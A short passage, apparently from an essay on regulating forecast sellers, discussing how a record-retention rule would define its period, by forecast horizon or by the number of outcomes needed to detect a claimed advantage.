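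Such a rule would still need to define "enough". If regulators based the retention period on the forecast horizon alone, the recommender could discard each list after a year. If they based it on the number of outcomes needed to detect skill, they would have to assume how large the seller's advantage is, because a small advantage takes many more outcomes to detect. Regulators could use the advantage each seller advertises, so sellers that claim a larger one would be tested sooner.
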